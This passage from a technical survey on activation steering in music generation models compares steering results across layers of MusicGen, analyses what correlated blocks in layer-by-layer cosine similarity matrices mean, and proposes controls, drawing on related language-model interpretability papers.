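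The coefficient was tested from 0 to 5 and gave smooth, predictable shifts up to about 1.5. Above that, the distance rose sharply, the clips developed audible artefacts and the music sometimes moved away from the intended concept.

The number of prompts mattered less. Ten per pole were enough to change brightness clearly, and most of the improvement came within the first 10–25. The random error in the vector is about three times as large with ten prompts as with 100, but this was apparently tolerable for a contrast as strong as bright against dark.

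It is less certain that the vectors isolate tempo and timbre. The slow prompts ask for "calm" or "restful" music and the fast ones for "lively" or "exhilarating" music, so the tempo vector probably also carries some mood. The centroid also falls when cymbals drop out of a piece, even if the remaining instruments sound the same.

### Steering in the second half of the network

Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen-Large at 50%, 75% and 96% of its depth, all deeper than the block that Facchiano and colleagues found. Their experiment therefore can't confirm or contradict that finding, but it can show whether steering still works in later layers.

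They trained sparse autoencoders on recordings without a text prompt and kept the directions that were active in 1–25% of the tracks, which excluded those too rare to interpret or too common to mean anything specific. To name a direction, they gave the ten clips that activated it most strongly to the multimodal model Gemini 1.5 Flash and ran a set of audio classifiers on them. They then used the CLAP score to measure how well each suggested label fitted the clips.

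In MusicGen-Large, the average label score rises with depth, so directions in later layers are easier to describe in words, or at least in words that CLAP associates with the sound. If steering followed the same pattern, layer 46 would be the best of the three layers to steer.

To steer with a direction, Singh and colleagues added it to the residual stream at its own layer:

x′ = x + α β d

In this formula, d is the direction, β is its highest activation in the ten clips used to name it, and α is the strength, which they set to 1. The prompt was always "Simple melody". They counted a direction as steerable if the steered clip was more similar to those ten clips than the unsteered clip was, again measured with CLAP. The autoencoder's sparsity setting k is the number of directions that may be active at once.

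| Layer | Relative depth | Steerable, k = 100 | Steerable, k = 32 | Both settings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 96 of 408 (23.5%) | 44 of 149 (29.5%) | 25% |
| 36 | 75% | 46 of 131 (35.1%) | 39 of 135 (28.9%) | 32% |
| 46 | 96% | 27 of 177 (15.3%) | 16 of 71 (22.5%) | 17% |

Layer 46 has the lowest share in both settings, despite its better labels. This is consistent with the idea that steering needs enough later layers to act on the change. Layer 36 is clearly ahead of layer 24 with k = 100, but the two are practically equal with k = 32, so layer 36's advantage is less reliable.

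The absolute shares are hard to interpret because the experiment didn't test a meaningless change for comparison. Such a change would also make some clips more similar to the examples by luck, so part of the 15–35% may be chance. On the other hand, Singh and colleagues used only one strength, the highest activation in the examples, and held it throughout the clip. Some directions might have worked at a lower strength that did less damage to the music.

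Their listening test does include a random vector of the same size as the steering vector. In 100 trials, the ten listeners chose the properly steered clip 66 times and the randomly steered and unsteered clips 17 times each. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, not just its size. However, the clips came from the 50 most steerable directions, so the 66% describes the method at its best.

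A concept can also appear at more than one depth. One direction at layer 12 (25%) responds to folk drones on wind instruments, and one at layer 36 (75%) responds to Eastern European folk wind music. They share five of their ten most strongly activating clips. A direction for jazzy brass at layer 24 shares half of its top clips with a direction for syncopated brass near the end of the network. Someone who wants more brass may therefore have several layers to choose from, each with a slightly different version of the concept.

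### Giving every layer a different weight

Zhao and colleagues steered all 48 layers of MusicGen-Large but set the strength separately for each. They used a recursive feature machine to compute the steering vectors from SynTheory, the dataset of synthetic clips that vary one element of music theory at a time.

At each layer, the method first fits a predictor that estimates, for example, how likely a clip is to contain the note C. The input is the layer's activation averaged over the clip. For each clip i, it then calculates the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which a small change in the activation raises the prediction fastest. It combines the gradients of all n clips in a matrix:

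M = (1/n) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

The eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue is the direction to which the predictor is most sensitive on average. Suppose that two clips have the gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Then M has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the top direction is (1, 0). The second number matters for each clip, but in opposite ways, and has less weight overall. The method next stretches the activations along the sensitive directions, fits a new predictor and repeats this for 15 rounds. Zhao and colleagues keep the round with the best validation score and use its top direction q to steer:

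h′(l) = h(l) + η w(l) q(l)

The coefficient η sets the overall strength, and w(l) is the weight of layer l. It depends on the layer's probe score s(l), rescaled so that the worst layer has 0 and the best has 1:

w(l) = s(l)^(1/κ)

Zhao and colleagues call this exponential weighting, but with their preferred κ of 0.95, the weight is almost proportional to the score. For example, a layer with a rescaled score of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.48.

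### Fewer layers or fewer steps

In early tests, adding the vectors with equal strength at all 48 layers and every step harmed the sound and made the music follow the prompt less closely. To fix this, Zhao and colleagues tried weighting the layers, steering only those with the best probe scores, and steering at randomly chosen steps. In the results below, accuracy is the share of clips that a separate probe assigns to the target class. The Fréchet distance compares the steered clips with unsteered music from the same model. The CLAP score measures how well the music matches the text prompt, and is 0.332 without steering.

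| Layers | Share of steps | Accuracy | Fréchet distance | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 48, equal | 100% | 0.964 | 0.599 | 0.155 |
| all 48, weighted by probe score | 100% | 0.961 | 0.465 | 0.194 |
| best 24 | 100% | 0.967 | 0.555 | 0.158 |
| best 12 | 100% | 0.882 | 0.225 | 0.263 |
| best 8 | 100% | 0.678 | 0.157 | 0.291 |
| best 4 | 100% | 0.398 | 0.109 | 0.309 |
| all 48, equal | 45% | 0.884 | 0.197 | 0.287 |
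| all 48, equal | 30% | 0.697 | 0.118 | 0.306 |
| all 48, equal | 15% | 0.348 | 0.108 | 0.348 |

Steering half of the layers is enough to reach the full accuracy, and steering only the best 12 reaches 0.882 with far less damage. Steering all 48 layers at 45% of the steps gives the same accuracy, with a slightly lower distance and a better match with the prompt. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the total amount of steering rather than from particular layers.

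Some evidence suggests that the choice of layers matters. Steering the best eight layers at every step makes 17% of the possible additions and reaches an accuracy of 0.678. Steering all layers at 15% of the steps makes nearly as many additions but reaches only 0.348. However, steering the best eight also moves the music further from the unsteered clips, so they may be layers where any change has a large effect. Zhao and colleagues did not test eight random layers or the eight with the lowest probe scores, which would show whether the scores are a good guide to which layers to steer.

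Zhao and colleagues name only one favoured layer, number 37 (77% depth), which had the best probe for notes. This fits the finding by Kanatas and colleagues that autoregressive models represent tonal properties most clearly in their deepest layers. Layer 37 is much deeper than the block at 21–38% that supplied the best vectors for tempo and brightness. Pitch might be easier to steer in deeper layers than tempo is, but Zhao and colleagues chose layer 37 for its probe and did not steer it alone.

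### Notes are easier to steer than scales

For their main results, Zhao and colleagues combined the layer weights with steering at 30% of the steps. They used 250 prompts per class and four coefficients from 0.15 to 0.60.

| Concept | Accuracy by guessing | At coefficient 0.15 | At coefficient 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 0.083 | 0.231 | 0.824 |
| Intervals | 0.083 | 0.121 | 0.223 |
| Time signatures | 0.125 | 0.172 | 0.245 |
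| Chord quality | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.344 |
| Chord progressions | 0.053 | 0.070 | 0.114 |
| Scales | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.176 |

The main result is that accuracy for notes rose from 0.23 with the weakest steering to 0.82 with stronger steering. At the highest coefficient, the clips still followed their prompts fairly well, with a CLAP score of 0.303 compared with 0.332 for unsteered music.

The probes that score the clips are of the same kind as those that supplied the vectors, which could make steering look more effective than it is. For notes, Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the sound directly and counted a clip as correct if the target note had the most energy. Steering raised the share of correct clips from 18.5% to 66.5%, so it does change the notes, though less than the probe scores suggest. Naming the note in the prompt without steering gave 36.0%, and combining the prompt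 with the strongest steering gave 85.1%.

Steering barely works for scales, even though the same method can identify the scale of a recording with an accuracy of 0.956. A linear probe scored only 0.158 for scales, hardly better than guessing. This may explain why steering is weak: if a layer encodes scales in a way that a weighted sum cannot read, adding a single direction may not be able to change them either. However, steering can also be weak for concepts that a linear probe reads well. A linear probe identified chord quality with an accuracy of 0.834, but steering raised the score for chord quality only from 0.271 to 0.344.

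Tempo responded more to steering towards slow music than towards fast music. Zhao and colleagues found that beat trackers missed tempo differences the researchers could hear, so they counted sound onsets per second, giving stronger onsets more weight. Going from the weakest to the strongest setting lowered this rate from 26.2 to 18.7 when steering towards slow music, but raised it only from 30.5 to 31.7 when steering towards fast music. The slow vector also changed the tempo more than the fast one in MusicGen-Melody.

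Twelve listeners rated clips for sound quality and for how well they matched the intended concept, with one score for both.

| Method | Chords | Intervals | Notes | Tempo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 59.7 | 54.8 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| Basic version of the method | 69.2 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 73.3 |
| Layer weights and 30% of steps | 73.5 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.4 |

The refinements helped most with intervals and made no difference to tempo. Even the basic version scored higher than no steering, so listeners apparently accepted some loss of quality in exchange for the requested change. The refined version changes both the layers and the timing, so the test can't show which of these two refinements listeners preferred.

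### Attention heads across all layers

Koo and colleagues also do not pick a single layer. Their method, SMITIN, steers attention heads throughout MusicGen-Large and weights them by probe accuracy. They compared this with steering only the heads whose probes were most accurate. In both cases, the model had to continue a three-second recording while adding drums, bass, guitar or piano. They measured success as the share of the new music in which the monitoring probes detected the added instrument, averaged over the four instruments.

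| Heads steered | Share of all 1,536 heads | Success | Fréchet Audio Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 7.4% | 0.319 |
| best 16 | 1% | 13.8% | 0.325 |
| best 128 | 8% | 23.2% | 0.341 |
| best 512 | 33% | 39.5% | 0.359 |
| best 1,024 | 67% | 54.1% | 0.423 |
| all, weighted by probe accuracy | 100% | 23.3% | 0.336 |

Koo and colleagues change the instruments more successfully as they steer more heads, even when the heads they add beyond the best 16 are less accurate. If a few specialised heads controlled the instruments, steering the best 16 should produce most of the effect. Each additional head also increases the total strength of the steering, so the result does not prove that control is evenly spread, but it makes it unlikely that only one or two layers are responsible.

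Timing again matters. SMITIN intervenes at every fifth step and stops when it detects the instrument. With the 64 most accurate heads, this gave a success rate of 17.5% and a distance of 0.332. Steering the same number of heads with the same coefficient at every step, without stopping, raised the success rate to 49.9% and the distance to 0.420. The choice of steps changed the outcome about as much as increasing the number of heads from 64 to 1,024.

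The source of the vector had a smaller effect. When Koo and colleagues replaced the probe weights with the difference in means for each head, success rose from 23.3% to 27.8% and the distance from 0.336 to 0.341. They kept the probe weights because they considered sound quality more important. In their listening test, clips made with SMITIN averaged 3.34 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.35 for clips without steering.

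Since the success rate relies on probes inside MusicGen, Koo and colleagues compared it with four separate instrument recognisers. The average correlations were between 0.53 and 0.75. The success rate is a reasonable guide to whether an instrument is present, but a weaker one for piano, where two of the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.40.

### Genre at a single layer

Joe and colleagues steered genre in MusicGen-Small at one layer, chosen for how clearly it separated genres. They clustered each layer's activations without using genre labels, then compared the clusters with the labels. Their main measure was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random groups. They also trained linear probes. They added the steering vector just before the layer that represented genre best. They do not give that layer's number or report results from steering at other layers,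 so the experiment shows that genre can be steered but not at what depth.

They tested four changes of genre and compared steering with a text prompt that described the target genre.

| Change | Change in CLAP score with steering | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rock to classical | +0.108 | +0.096 |
| Classical to electronic | +0.206 | +0.128 |
| Electronic to jazz | −0.036 | −0.088 |
| Jazz to rock | +0.152 | +0.047 |

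Steering did better than the prompt in all four genre changes, but in the change from electronic music to jazz, both methods made the clips less similar to the target. Seven trained musicians and 17 other people also chose which of two clips blended the genres better. For electronic to jazz, the musicians still chose the steered clip in 78.5% of trials and the others in 69.6%. Across all four changes, the musicians chose the steered clip in 74–81% of trials and the others in 60–73%.

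The steered clips kept some features of the original recording, such as its tempo and melody. Joe and colleagues suggest that this is because MusicGen represents different features at different layers, so steering at the layer for genre doesn't change the others. A simpler explanation is that the genre vector points in a different direction from the tempo and melody vectors at the same layer. Adding the genre vector at each of the 24 layers in turn could distinguish between these explanations. If Joe and colleagues are right, the tempo and melody should change more at some layers than at others.

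## What do blocks in a layer-by-layer cosine similarity matrix show?

In *Activation Patching for Interpretable Steering in Music Generation*, Facchiano and colleagues found that steering vectors from layers 10–18 of MusicGen-Melody were the most effective for tempo and brightness. The same layers stood out when the researchers compared the vectors directly, without generating music. The vectors fell into three groups of consecutive layers.

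### Building the matrix

Difference-in-means produces one steering vector per layer. The cosine similarity between the vectors from layers i and j is

C(i, j) = v(i) · v(j) / (|v(i)| |v(j)|)

Dividing by the lengths removes the effect of vectors growing with depth, so only their directions count. For example, suppose that three layers have the vectors (1, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 2). Their similarities are:

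| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

A 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs of different layers, so researchers usually plot the matrix as a heatmap. A run of layers whose vectors point in similar directions appears as a bright square on the diagonal, called a correlated block.

Comparing layers by cosine similarity only makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream. In a network without such a stream, the fifth number at one layer has no particular connection with the fifth number at the next.

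### Three blocks in MusicGen

Facchiano and colleagues report three strongly correlated blocks. The central block covers layers 10–18, which is probably 21–38% of the network's depth. They don't give the boundaries of the other two blocks or say whether the matrix compares tempo or brightness vectors.

They take the matrix as evidence that several layers represent a musical attribute together, and describe the vectors from layers 10–18 as forming a "coherent subspace". A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining a few directions, such as a plane within three-dimensional space. High cosine similarity is a stricter condition, because two perpendicular vectors can lie in the same plane and still have a cosine similarity of zero. If the vectors in the block are very similar, they point in nearly the same direction.

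If layers 10–18 all represent fast music in nearly the same direction, the vector from layer 16 is a good substitute for the one from layer 11, which would help explain why one vector works at many depths. But Facchiano and colleagues added their chosen vector at every layer, and about 39 of the 48 layers are outside the central block. A shared direction within the block can't explain why the vector would work at those layers.

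A simpler explanation for the layers before the block is that the vector stays in the residual stream until it reaches the block. It isn't clear that the additions after the block help at all, since Facchiano and colleagues don't report a test without them.

The match between the central block and the best steering layers is also partly expected. Vectors that point in similar directions should have similar effects on the music, so a layer scan should give fairly even results within a block, and these may change at its edges. This doesn't explain why the central block steers better than the other two.

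### How similar would the vectors be anyway?

Neighbouring vectors are similar by default because each layer adds an update to what is already in the residual stream. If we average the activations over the fast and slow prompts and subtract, the steering vectors follow the same rule:

v(l+1) = v(l) + u(l)

Here u(l) is the average update for fast prompts minus the average update for slow prompts. Suppose that each u(l) is r times as long as v(l) and perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the next vector has length

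|v(l+1)| = √(1 + r²) |v(l)|

If the later updates are also perpendicular to v(l), the dot product of v(l) with the vector k layers later stays at |v(l)|². The similarity is then the ratio of the two lengths:

C(l, l+k) = |v(l)| / |v(l+k)| = (1 + r²)^(−k/2)

| Layers apart | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
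| 8 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If each layer adds a perpendicular update 0.3 times the vector's length, layers 10 and 18 would have a similarity of 0.71 even if the network did nothing to keep tempo in the same direction. Treating updates as perpendicular is a simplification, but a reasonable one for some layers. Lad and colleagues found that the outputs of neighbouring layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL were close to perpendicular in the second half of both networks.

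If r is the same at every layer, the matrix shows a bright band along the diagonal that fades gradually with distance. A block boundary requires an unusually large update. An update twice as long as the vector multiplies the similarity between any layer before it and any layer after it by 1/√5, or about 0.45. Adding one such update to the eight smaller ones lowers the similarity from 0.71 to 0.32. Two large updates are enough to produce three blocks. The next table assumes that they come just before layers 10 and 19, and that r = 0.3 everywhere else.

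| | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Layer 10 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Layer 18 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Layer 19 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 1 |

In this example, layers 10 and 18 are much more similar than layers 9 and 10, although they are eight times as far apart. Layer 10 produces most of the direction that layers 10–18 share, and layers 11–18 mainly pass it on. A block can therefore result mostly from one layer, even if it looks like nine layers acting together.

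A block can also be wider because it is deeper in the network. If the residual stream starts at zero and every update has the same length, the similarity between layers j and k is √(j/k). This is 0.71 both between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 24 and 48. A large late block may therefore only mean that each update is small compared with what is already in the stream.

The pattern inside a block is more informative than its average brightness. Suppose that the network actively maintains one direction and each layer adds its own perpendicular component, q times as long, which the next layer removes. Any two layers then have a similarity of

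1 / (1 + q²)

regardless of the distance between them. With q = 0.5, this is 0.8 for layers 10 and 11 and also for layers 10 and 18. With perpendicular updates that stay in the stream and r = 0.3, the similarity falls from 0.96 to 0.71 over the same distance. A coarse colour scale could make these two blocks look alike.

Checking how many dimensions the block occupies would not settle the question either. In the example with r = 0.3, if we scale the nine vectors to length one, a single direction captures at least 88% of their total squared length. The vectors lie close to a one-dimensional subspace simply because each contains the previous one.

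### The chance level

Two random vectors with many numbers are almost perpendicular. To see how close they come, rotate the coordinates until one of them lies along the first axis. Its cosine similarity with the other is then the other's first coordinate, once we scale that vector to length one. The squares of its d coordinates add up to one, so each averages 1/d. The similarity between random vectors therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

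1 / √d

MusicGen-Melody probably has 1,536 numbers per activation, like other 1.5-billion-parameter versions of MusicGen. With that many numbers, the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.026, so even a similarity of 0.1 is almost four standard deviations above zero.

The similarity expected between independent random vectors is a very weak baseline for comparing layers. Vectors at different layers are far from independent, because they share a residual stream and the matrix uses the same prompts at each layer. Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. If almost all of the variation lay in 50 dimensions, the cosine similarity between random vectors in those dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.14. A similarity of 0.7 is clearly above chance even then, but the more relevant baseline is the similarity that the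 residual stream produces by default.

### Directions that rotate with depth

Similar comparisons for language models have produced widely varying results. The broadest, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), covers 17 concepts in 29 models. Henry computed difference-in-means vectors from the last token of matched sentences and scored each layer by how well it separated the two kinds of sentence. Peaks in this score divided each network into regions, with an average of 2.21 regions per concept and model.

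The vectors at the start and end of a region had an average similarity of 0.285. In 91.5% of the 493 combinations of concept and model, it was below 0.5. Henry estimates that measurement error alone would lower the similarity only to 0.970, so the vectors point in different directions. The actual change may be greater, because Henry used absolute values, which treat a complete reversal as no change.

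The rotation was uneven. The largest change between neighbouring layers averaged 0.380, which is a cosine similarity of 0.62. An update perpendicular to the vector would have to be about 1.3 times as long as the vector to cause this change. Some single layers in language models therefore make updates large enough to create a visible edge in a similarity matrix.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found similarly fast rotation in vectors for risk-taking, computed with nine methods in four chat models of 28–34 layers each. For most methods, similarity was about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to chance between layers eight apart. This matches the r = 1 column above, where each update is as long as the vector itself.

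The exception was one method whose vectors still had a similarity of about 0.4–0.5 when they came from layers 14–16 apart. This method averages activations over the answers that the model writes as a risk-seeking or cautious character, whereas most of the others use one token at the end of the prompt. Averaging over many tokens may remove position-specific content that changes quickly from layer to layer. Facchiano and colleagues also used a single token at the end of the prompt, so MusicGen's strong blocks are unexpected given these results.

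Low similarity between two layers does not prove that a model represents the concept differently in them, because the residual stream's coordinates may rotate for all concepts at once. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) discusses methods that measure this rotation, including one it attributes to Bhattacharya and Kolli, which splits the change between two layers into a rotation and a remainder. The results of Kocielnik and colleagues fit this idea. Each vector rotated with depth, but vectors from related methods stayed similar within a layer. Averaging each vector over the layers before comparing them would have changed the similarities by a factor of about eight and hidden this relationship.

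### Directions that stay aligned

Other vectors stay aligned across many more layers. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models acknowledge in their written reasoning that a prompt contained a hint about the answer. They computed a separate vector for each of four kinds of hint, using the layer where a probe for acknowledgement worked best.

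In Gemma-3 12B, which has 48 layers, three of the four vectors were similar:

| Hints | Layers | Relative depth | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor's opinion and hidden metadata | 15 and 12 | 31% and 25% | 0.65 |
| professor's opinion and unethical insider tip | 15 and 41 | 31% and 85% | 0.82 |
| hidden metadata and unethical insider tip | 12 and 41 | 25% and 85% | 0.49 |

The two vectors in the second pair are 26 layers apart and come from different prompts, so quirks of a shared prompt set cannot easily explain their similarity of 0.82. The fourth vector, for a hint about how the answer would be graded, comes from layer 7 (15%) and is unrelated to the others.

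However, the similarity between vectors did not reliably predict how well they steered. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from three datasets had similarities of 0.33–0.46 but little or no effect on two of those datasets. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from layer 3 (6% depth) steered the model on another dataset despite pointing in a different direction from that dataset's vector. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues used optimisation to find vectors that had similar effects to the difference-in-means vectors from the same layer, although the two kinds were almost perpendicular (similarities between −0.04 and 0.04). So even if MusicGen's central block contains good steering vectors, their similarity may not be the reason.

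### Copies in neighbouring layers

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, studied individual sparse autoencoder features to make language models rely on a passage in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In Gemma-2-9B, an important feature for this was at layer 28 of 42 (67%).

Zhang and colleagues looked for the most similar feature at other layers and found near-copies in the adjacent ones, but both the similarity and the steering effect of the matching features faded with distance. They estimate that the pattern mainly forms and acts in layers 26–29 (62–69% of the model's depth), which would be a block only four layers wide in a cosine matrix.

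Adding the layer-28 direction at earlier layers steered MusicGen about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. So a vector can work at a layer that has no similar direction of its own, and MusicGen's layers may not need to share a subspace for one vector to work at many depths.

Different directions can also lead to similar results later in the model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change caused by an early vector became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers, yet many of the vectors improved accuracy by similar amounts.

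Sinii and colleagues then compared the average changes that reached the final layer, which formed roughly three groups depending on the layer where the vector was added. With the 28 layers numbered from 0, the groups were layers 0–17 (4–64% of depth), 18–26 (68–96%) and 27 (100%). Excluding the last layer, every pair of changes had a similarity of at least 0.75. The same calculation for MusicGen would show whether the effects of vectors from its three blocks still differ when they reach the output.

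### Blocks in maps of whole activations

Researchers also compare complete activations across layers, without singling out a concept, and these maps often contain blocks too. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between activations at different layers of Llama 2. In the 40-layer version, the first layer formed its own group, the next three formed another, and almost all the rest formed a large middle group that ended one or two layers before the output. This middle group extends from about 13% to 95% of the model's depth, a much larger share than MusicGen's central block.

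Sun and colleagues tested whether the middle layers share a representation by skipping or reordering them in the 32-layer version. Performance declined gradually, so these layers can evidently use activations from other depths. Performance collapsed when they replaced the middle layers with copies of the central one, so the layers perform different computations on similar input.

*No Free Swap* (2026) identifies a block of layers entirely from swap tests, which measure how much GPT-2 Medium's predictions change when two layers trade places. Across all 276 pairs, swaps do relatively little damage within a cluster spanning layers 3–12 of 0–23 (17–54%). A cosine block in MusicGen shows only that the layers' vectors are similar, not whether the layers respond to them in the same way.

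Concepts can change direction between layers even when the layers' activations are very similar. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes a language model with three activation blocks, at layers 1–3 (3–8%), 4–35 (11–97%) and 36 (100%). Yet sparse autoencoder features from layers 10 and 15 (28% and 42%) were mostly active close to the layer they came from. Lawson and colleagues also found single-layer features, although activations at adjacent layers were similar in their models, especially the larger ones.

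### When a few examples create a block

The best explanation of what can cause a block comes from image classifiers. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found large blocks in networks that were big relative to their training data. The layers in a block shared the same main pattern of variation, but this pattern differed between networks. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022), by the same team, traced the blocks to a small number of images.

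Both papers measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of images. Each layer's activations vary along several principal components. If uᵢ lists the images' positions along component i and λᵢ is the amount of variation along it, then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ λ′ⱼ (uᵢ · u′ⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σλ′ⱼ²)

The symbols with a prime belong to the other layer, and each u has length one. Because the formula multiplies the amounts of variation, large components dominate. Suppose that both layers have one component with variation 10 and nine with variation 1. If the large components are identical and the nine small ones are unrelated, CKA is 100/109, or about 0.92, so the layers appear almost the same.

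Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that a few images had far larger values on the main component than other images did. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another of the same design they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did.

Removing the 10% of test images with the largest values made the block disappear in all three networks tested this way. In one, removing 1% was enough. Preventing blocks during training did not make the networks less accurate on new images, so the blocks were not essential to the task.

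Steering vectors are averages, so a few unusual prompts could have a similar effect on them. Suppose that the tempo parts of the vectors at different layers have length 1 and are all perpendicular. If one of the 100 fast prompts also adds a component of length 200 that stays the same across layers, it contributes 2 to the average. The similarity between any two layers is then

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

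This would look like a strong tempo block, although the layers share only a quirk of one prompt. The example is extreme, and ordinary prompts may never produce such a component. But because the steering vector is an average, the matrix alone is not enough to rule it out.

### Controls for the MusicGen blocks

A first check is to compute the vectors from separate halves of the prompts. If the layer 10 vector comes from half A and the layer 18 vector from half B, the two vectors no longer share accidental features of individual prompts. For example, if each vector has a tempo part of length 1 and an accidental part of length 0.7, and only the accidental part is common to both layers, using the same prompts for both vectors gives a similarity of 0.49/1.49, or 0.33, while using separate halves gives about zero.

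Using fewer prompts makes each vector noisier, which lowers all similarities. Experimenters can correct for this by dividing by the agreement between the two halves at the same layer:

C(10, 18) ≈ C(10A, 18B) / √(C(10A, 10B) × C(18A, 18B))

If the similarity across layers is 0.60 and the two halves of the prompts have a similarity of 0.80 within each layer, the corrected value is 0.75. Splitting the prompts doesn't remove features that correlate with tempo in both halves, such as the calm mood of the slow prompts. Removing the effect of mood would require new prompts in which mood and tempo vary independently.

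The influence of individual prompts is also easy to measure. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of prompts. If this similarity is low for most pairs, the vector may reflect a few extreme cases. The result depends on the pairing, so the prompts in each pair should match apart from the concept being tested, such as a lively and a calm guitar tune. Experimenters could also check whether the block remains when they leave out the prompts whose activations have the largest norms.

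Shuffling the labels shows how much of the matrix has nothing to do with tempo. The experimenter splits the same 200 prompts into two random groups, computes a difference-in-means vector at each layer and builds a new matrix. Repeating this many times gives the range of similarities this network produces for these prompts when the grouping is random. If the same three blocks appear in these matrices, they reflect how the network handles prompts in general. Similarities within a block would have to exceed this range to be attributed to tempo.

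The number of possible shuffles limits how small the p-value from such a test can be. Kocielnik and colleagues used one to compare directions for risk-taking behaviour with directions for self-reported risk-taking. They had only seven directions, which allowed 21 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value could not fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. With 200 prompts, the possible shuffles are too many for this limit to matter in practice.

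Mean-centring removes a constant that all activations at a layer share. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-2 XL's activations over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. Without centring, all three averages pointed most strongly towards the same words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean activation of ordinary text, the fantasy average pointed towards words such as "enchanted" and "magical".

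Difference-in-means already cancels a constant b that is the same for both sets of prompts:

(fast + b) − (slow + b) = fast − slow

Mean-centring should therefore leave the MusicGen matrix unchanged if the vectors are differences. It would matter for a matrix of average activations for fast prompts alone, and for maps of whole activations such as those of Sun and colleagues. If two layers shared a constant vector twice as long as the informative part, that constant alone could produce a similarity of 0.8.

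The most direct test is to steer across a block boundary. Layers 13 and 17 are in the same block, while layers 17 and 21 are equally far apart but in different blocks. An experimenter could add the layer-17 vector at layer 13 and the layer-21 vector at layer 17, adjusting the strength for the length of the activation vectors, and compare the change in tempo with the effect of each layer's own vector. If the boundary matters for steering, the vector from the other layer should do clearly worse in the second case. The reverse swaps would help separate the effect of the boundary from that of depth.

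A further version removes the part that two vectors have in common. For vectors of length one from layers 10 and 18,

remainder = v(18) − C(10, 18) v(10)

If the similarity is 0.71, the remainder also has a length of about 0.71. The experimenter can scale the remainder to length one and add it at layer 18. If the scaled remainder doesn't change the tempo, the effect depends on the shared direction, as Facchiano and colleagues' interpretation implies. If it does change the tempo, layer 18 has another direction for tempo that the similarity matrix doesn't show.

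## Do diffusion models for music also rely on their middle layers?

In diffusion models for music, a few layers account for most of a prompt's influence, but they are not always in the middle. Staniszewski and colleagues tested three models and found the most influential layers about a third of the way through Ace-Step, at or just past the midpoint of Stable Audio Open, and 70–80% of the way through AudioLDM2. The first two are transformers with 24 cross-attention layers each, while AudioLDM2 is a U-Net with 64.

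### Changing the prompt for one layer

Staniszewski and colleagues patched the keys and values of one cross-attention layer at a time. These depend only on the prompt, so patching them is equivalent to giving that layer a different prompt while the other layers keep the original. The keys and values are the same at every denoising step, so the patch applies throughout generation and does not show at which steps the layer matters.

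The prompts come from MusicCaps, a collection of written descriptions of music. The concepts were the singer's gender, tempo, mood, several instruments and three genres (jazz, techno and reggae). For each concept, Staniszewski and colleagues selected up to 256 captions that mention it and had GPT-4 replace the relevant words to make what they call counterfactual pairs. A ballad with a "soft female vocal" became one with a "soft male vocal", and a folk song with a droning violin became one with a droning trumpet. They generated music for each prompt from eight different noise samples.

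Some replacements change more than one concept. The replacements that turn reggae into metal also change "chill" to "heavy" and "beach" to "concert". If a genre pair also changes the mood, genre and mood will seem to share layers even if the model handles them separately. The pairs for instruments and voices are less prone to this problem.

A layer's impact on a concept is the share of the prompt's effect that the layer produces by itself. This effect is measured by the similarity between the sound and the concept's name, using CLAP for the singer's gender and a version of MuQ that compares music with text for everything else. Each layer's score is its average impact across the concepts. Layer 8 of Ace-Step scores 0.49, so giving the new prompt to that layer alone has about half the effect of giving it to every layer.

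The score is unreliable for concepts the model can barely produce. If the full prompt raises the similarity by only 0.01, a chance difference of 0.005 looks like an impact of 0.5.

### Three models, three depths

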